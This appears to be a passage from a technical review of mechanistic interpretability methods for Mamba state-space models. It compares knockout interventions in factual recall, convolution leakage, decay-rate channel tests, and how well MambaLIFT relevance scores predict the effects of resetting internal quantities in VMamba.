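Knockout means removing one token's contribution to another position and measuring the change in the prediction. In a transformer, a researcher sets the score between two positions to minus infinity before softmax, so the attention weight becomes zero. The obvious equivalent in Mamba is to subtract the token's term from the unrolled sum.

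Sharma and colleagues tried this in Mamba-2.8b and found that the model could often still use information from the supposedly blocked token when copying text or recalling facts. They attribute this to the convolution, which covers four positions. Information about token k is therefore also in the recurrence's input at the next three positions, and it can "leak" from there to the position the researcher wants to protect.

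Removing the leaked parts is hard because SiLU acts on the mixture of tokens. As with LaTIM and the whole-block matrix, the result can reasonably be divided among the tokens in more than one way, and each way would give the recurrence a different input once the leaked parts were removed.

Sharma and colleagues therefore replaced the token's values just before the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens of Wikipedia text, in ten neighbouring layers at a time. This less selective intervention blocks the token's route through the convolution and recurrence to every later position, not just one.

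The intervention changes the selection parameters at the token's own position and the next three, as well as the token's content. If the token had been erasing earlier content, it may stop doing so. The intervention is therefore closer to replacing the token within a layer than to deleting one of its contributions, although it does not change the token's gate.

They tested 700 facts from six relations, such as which sport a person plays or which city a building is in, and measured the relative change in the probability of the right answer:

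- Blocking the tokens outside the subject lowered the probability by up to 50% in the early-middle layers. These tokens specify the relation, such as "professionally played".
- Blocking the subject lowered the probability most in the early layers, where the model has to combine the parts of a name, and again in layers 43 to 48 of 64.
- Blocking only the subject's last token had a marked effect around layers 20 and 21. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the model needs to have recognised the whole subject by then in order to recall facts about it.

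Because the method blocks information to all later tokens, it can't show whether information from the subject reached the last position directly or through a token in between.

### Deleting single entries

In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) went back to the simpler approach of setting the entry for a chosen pair of positions to zero in every channel's implicit attention matrix, without correcting for the leak. They did this in nine consecutive layers at a time.

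The prompts were 672 factual statements with the last word missing, such as "Beats Music is owned by", all of which every model in the main comparison completed correctly. The models included Mamba-1 and Mamba-2 in three sizes each, Falcon-Mamba and GPT-2. In each test, Endy and colleagues cut the last position off from one group of tokens:

| Tokens cut off from the last position | Mamba-1 | Mamba-2 | GPT-2 |
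|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | drop in the late-middle layers | drop in the late-middle layers | drop in the late-middle layers |
| Relation | drop in the later layers, then a sharp rise | drop in the later layers, then a sharp rise | large drop in the early layers, fading later |
| The last token itself | drop in the later layers, then a sharp rise | little dependence | little dependence |
| First token | little effect | little effect | marked effect |

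"Drop" and "rise" refer to the probability of the right answer. Llama 3 and Mistral, two other families of transformers, behaved much like GPT-2.

The subject result is the most reliable, because it appears in every model. In the Mamba models, the effect is strongest at about 70% of the model's depth. Sharma and colleagues' layers 43 to 48 are at 67% to 75%, so the results of two quite different interventions agree on the location. This is good evidence that, in those layers, Mamba's recurrence carries information from the subject to later positions.

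Sharma and colleagues found that the relation mattered in the early-middle layers, while Endy and colleagues found that it mattered later. This apparent disagreement may arise because Endy and colleagues blocked only the direct route to the last position. Perhaps the relation's tokens first exchange information among themselves, which only Sharma and colleagues' broader intervention would interrupt, and the result reaches the last position later.

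### The first token and the last

*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* left open whether the first token's large weights give it much effect. The knockout tests help answer this. The Mamba models tested, including Falcon-Mamba, did not depend on the first token as strongly as GPT-2 did, so a large weight on that token evidently doesn't make it important for recalling these facts. The first token might still matter elsewhere, because the studies used different texts and the knockout blocked only the route to the last position.

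When Endy and colleagues removed the last token's contribution to its own position in the final nine layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the right answer rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. They traced the rise to the last layer with narrower tests. Taken literally, this would mean that the last token's contribution had been lowering the probability of the right answer for nearly every fact. Endy and colleagues call the result surprising and don't explain it.

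The sudden rise to near certainty in the last layer of Mamba-1 may partly reflect the intervention itself. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models (2024)* warns that setting internal values to zero can push a model away from its normal activations, which undermines conclusions about what a component does. The last layer of Mamba-1 was presumably never trained with this term missing. Endy and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but argue that the effects are too localised for a general disturbance to explain them. That argument is convincing for the subject tokens, where a similar pattern appears in every model, but weaker for a sudden rise in one layer.

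### Slow and fast channels

Endy and colleagues also deleted the subject's entries in only some channels. They ranked channels by learned decay rate and compared the third that decays most slowly with the third that decays fastest. Deleting the entries in the slowest third had nearly the same effect as deleting them in all channels, while deleting them in the fastest third had almost no effect.

The formula for α predicts this, because the subject's weight in a fast channel is already close to zero by the end of the prompt. The result is reassuring, but it tests only the part of the matrix that comes from the fixed decay rates, not the part that depends on the text.

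### What a deleted entry can show

Deleting an entry leaves the rest of that layer's matrix unchanged. The blocked token still sets its own step size, so it erases what it erased before. In the erasing example, deleting token 2's entry would leave the output unchanged, while replacing token 2 would raise it by 0.72. Within the edited layer, knockout therefore tests a token's contribution, not the effect of replacing it.

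The layers above aren't frozen. The edit changes the vector at the last position, and the next layer computes that position's coefficients and gate from the changed vector. When the edit spans nine layers, the final change in probability reflects both the lost contributions and the resulting changes to coefficients and gates.

Deleting the subject's entries also doesn't remove the information that the convolution carries. In "Beats Music is owned by", the last word comes three places after "Music", so if each word is one token, the convolution carries some information about "Music" straight into the last position. Some of the subject's information also reaches the positions of "is" and "owned". The test may therefore underestimate the subject's effect and attribute part of it to the relation or to the last token. Endy and colleagues note that their method can't explain what the convolution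 and gate do.

Knockout also doesn't show that the matrix can predict which tokens matter. Endy and colleagues use the matrix to choose what to remove, but they don't compare the size of each removed contribution with the resulting change in probability. Deleting a term changes the recurrence's output by exactly the amount given by the matrix, because the output is a sum that includes that term. But larger contributions may not lead to larger changes in the model's answer. A researcher could test whether they do by deleting many individual terms in the same model and correlating their sizes with the effects on the answer.

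### Resetting internal quantities

Kakati and Puhan made this kind of comparison for the relevance that MambaLIFT assigns to each mechanism in VMamba. They reset one mechanism in one block to the value it had for the reference, let the model recompute everything after it, and measured how much the class score fell.

The table gives the rank correlation between a mechanism's relevance and the effect of resetting it, for three types of reference:

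| Mechanism reset | Noise | Average colour | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content (the values written to the state) | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Only the step size | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| The whole recurrent branch | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Only B | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Selection (step size, B and C together) | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Memory (what the state carries from earlier steps) | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
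| Only C | −0.16 | −0.22 | −0.04 |

Relevance predicts the effect of a reset only weakly even for content, and not at all for selection as a whole or for memory.

They also reset the memory in every block at once, using 250 images. With noise references, memory's share of the score difference was 0.30, which suggests that memory supported the predicted class. But resetting it raised the class score by 29% of the difference (an effect of −0.29). With an average-colour reference, the share was 0.10 and the effect −0.25. With a blurred reference, the share and effect had the same sign, at 0.56 and 0.15. Across images, the correlation between share and effect was 0.42 to 0.45, so relevance contained some information about which images depended more on memory, even where its average sign was wrong.

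### How interactions reverse the sign

Even if MambaLIFT has no errors, these mismatches can arise whenever a model multiplies two quantities that both change. Suppose an output is C × h. In the reference run, C is 3 and h is 0, so the output is 0. In the actual run, C is −1 and h is 2, so the output is −2.

MambaLIFT's equal split amounts to multiplying the change in each factor by the average of the other. The change in h is 2 and the average of C is 1, so h receives a relevance of +2. Resetting h to 0 instead keeps C at its actual value of −1. This raises the output from −2 to 0, so the effect of h was −2.

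| Factor | Relevance | Effect of resetting it |
|---|---|---|
| h | +2 | −2 |
| C | −4 | −8 |
| Sum | −2 | −10 |

The relevance scores add up to the actual change of −2, but the reset effects do not. Each reset removes the whole interaction between C and h, so adding the effects counts it twice, whereas relevance splits it in half between the two factors. Kakati and Puhan found the same discrepancy in VMamba. The effect of resetting a whole recurrent branch differed from the sum of the effects of resetting its parts by 0.54 to 0.93 units of the class score, compared with an average total score difference of 8.94.

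A reset can also combine values that would never occur together. When the researchers reset the memory, they applied decays computed from the actual image to a state computed from the reference. The relevance score averages over the two runs, but this combination occurs in neither of them. The later blocks then process it, which can widen the gap between the score and the reset's effect.

When the changes are very small, relevance and effect nearly agree, because the interaction shrinks much faster than the changes themselves. In the example, if C changes from −0.99 to −1 and h from 1.98 to 2, the relevance of h is −0.0199 and the effect of resetting it is −0.0200. Kakati and Puhan confirmed this in the full model. With a reference almost identical to the image and the special rule for convolutions turned off, relevance and effect agreed to within 0.14%.

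Small changes were also a good check on the code. When the researchers deliberately inserted a wrong derivative for SiLU, the relevance scores still added up to the right total, so checking conservation alone would have missed the error. The small-change test revealed it.

A frozen matrix wouldn't generally predict the effect of changing a whole token correctly, however small the change, because it leaves out the selection terms that MambaLIFT includes.

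### What the resets do not cover

The VMamba models have a one-number state and no output gate, which limits how far these results apply. With more numbers in the state, parts of the memory could fade at different rates and cancel one another. A gate would add another product and so another interaction, which could be important because the gate alone usually carried over the other clip's class in the swaps between VideoMamba clips.

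The correlations also concern MambaLIFT's relevance scores, not the implicit attention matrix. Kakati and Puhan did not compare frozen contributions with the effects of their resets, so a figure such as −0.09 for selection doesn't measure how well the raw matrix would predict those effects. The content reset comes closest to testing the matrix, because it changes the values written to the state but keeps the actual coefficients in that block. The matrix exactly determines the resulting change in the recurrence's output. How that change affects the class score depends on the normalisation, the projections and all the later blocks, which the matrix does not include.
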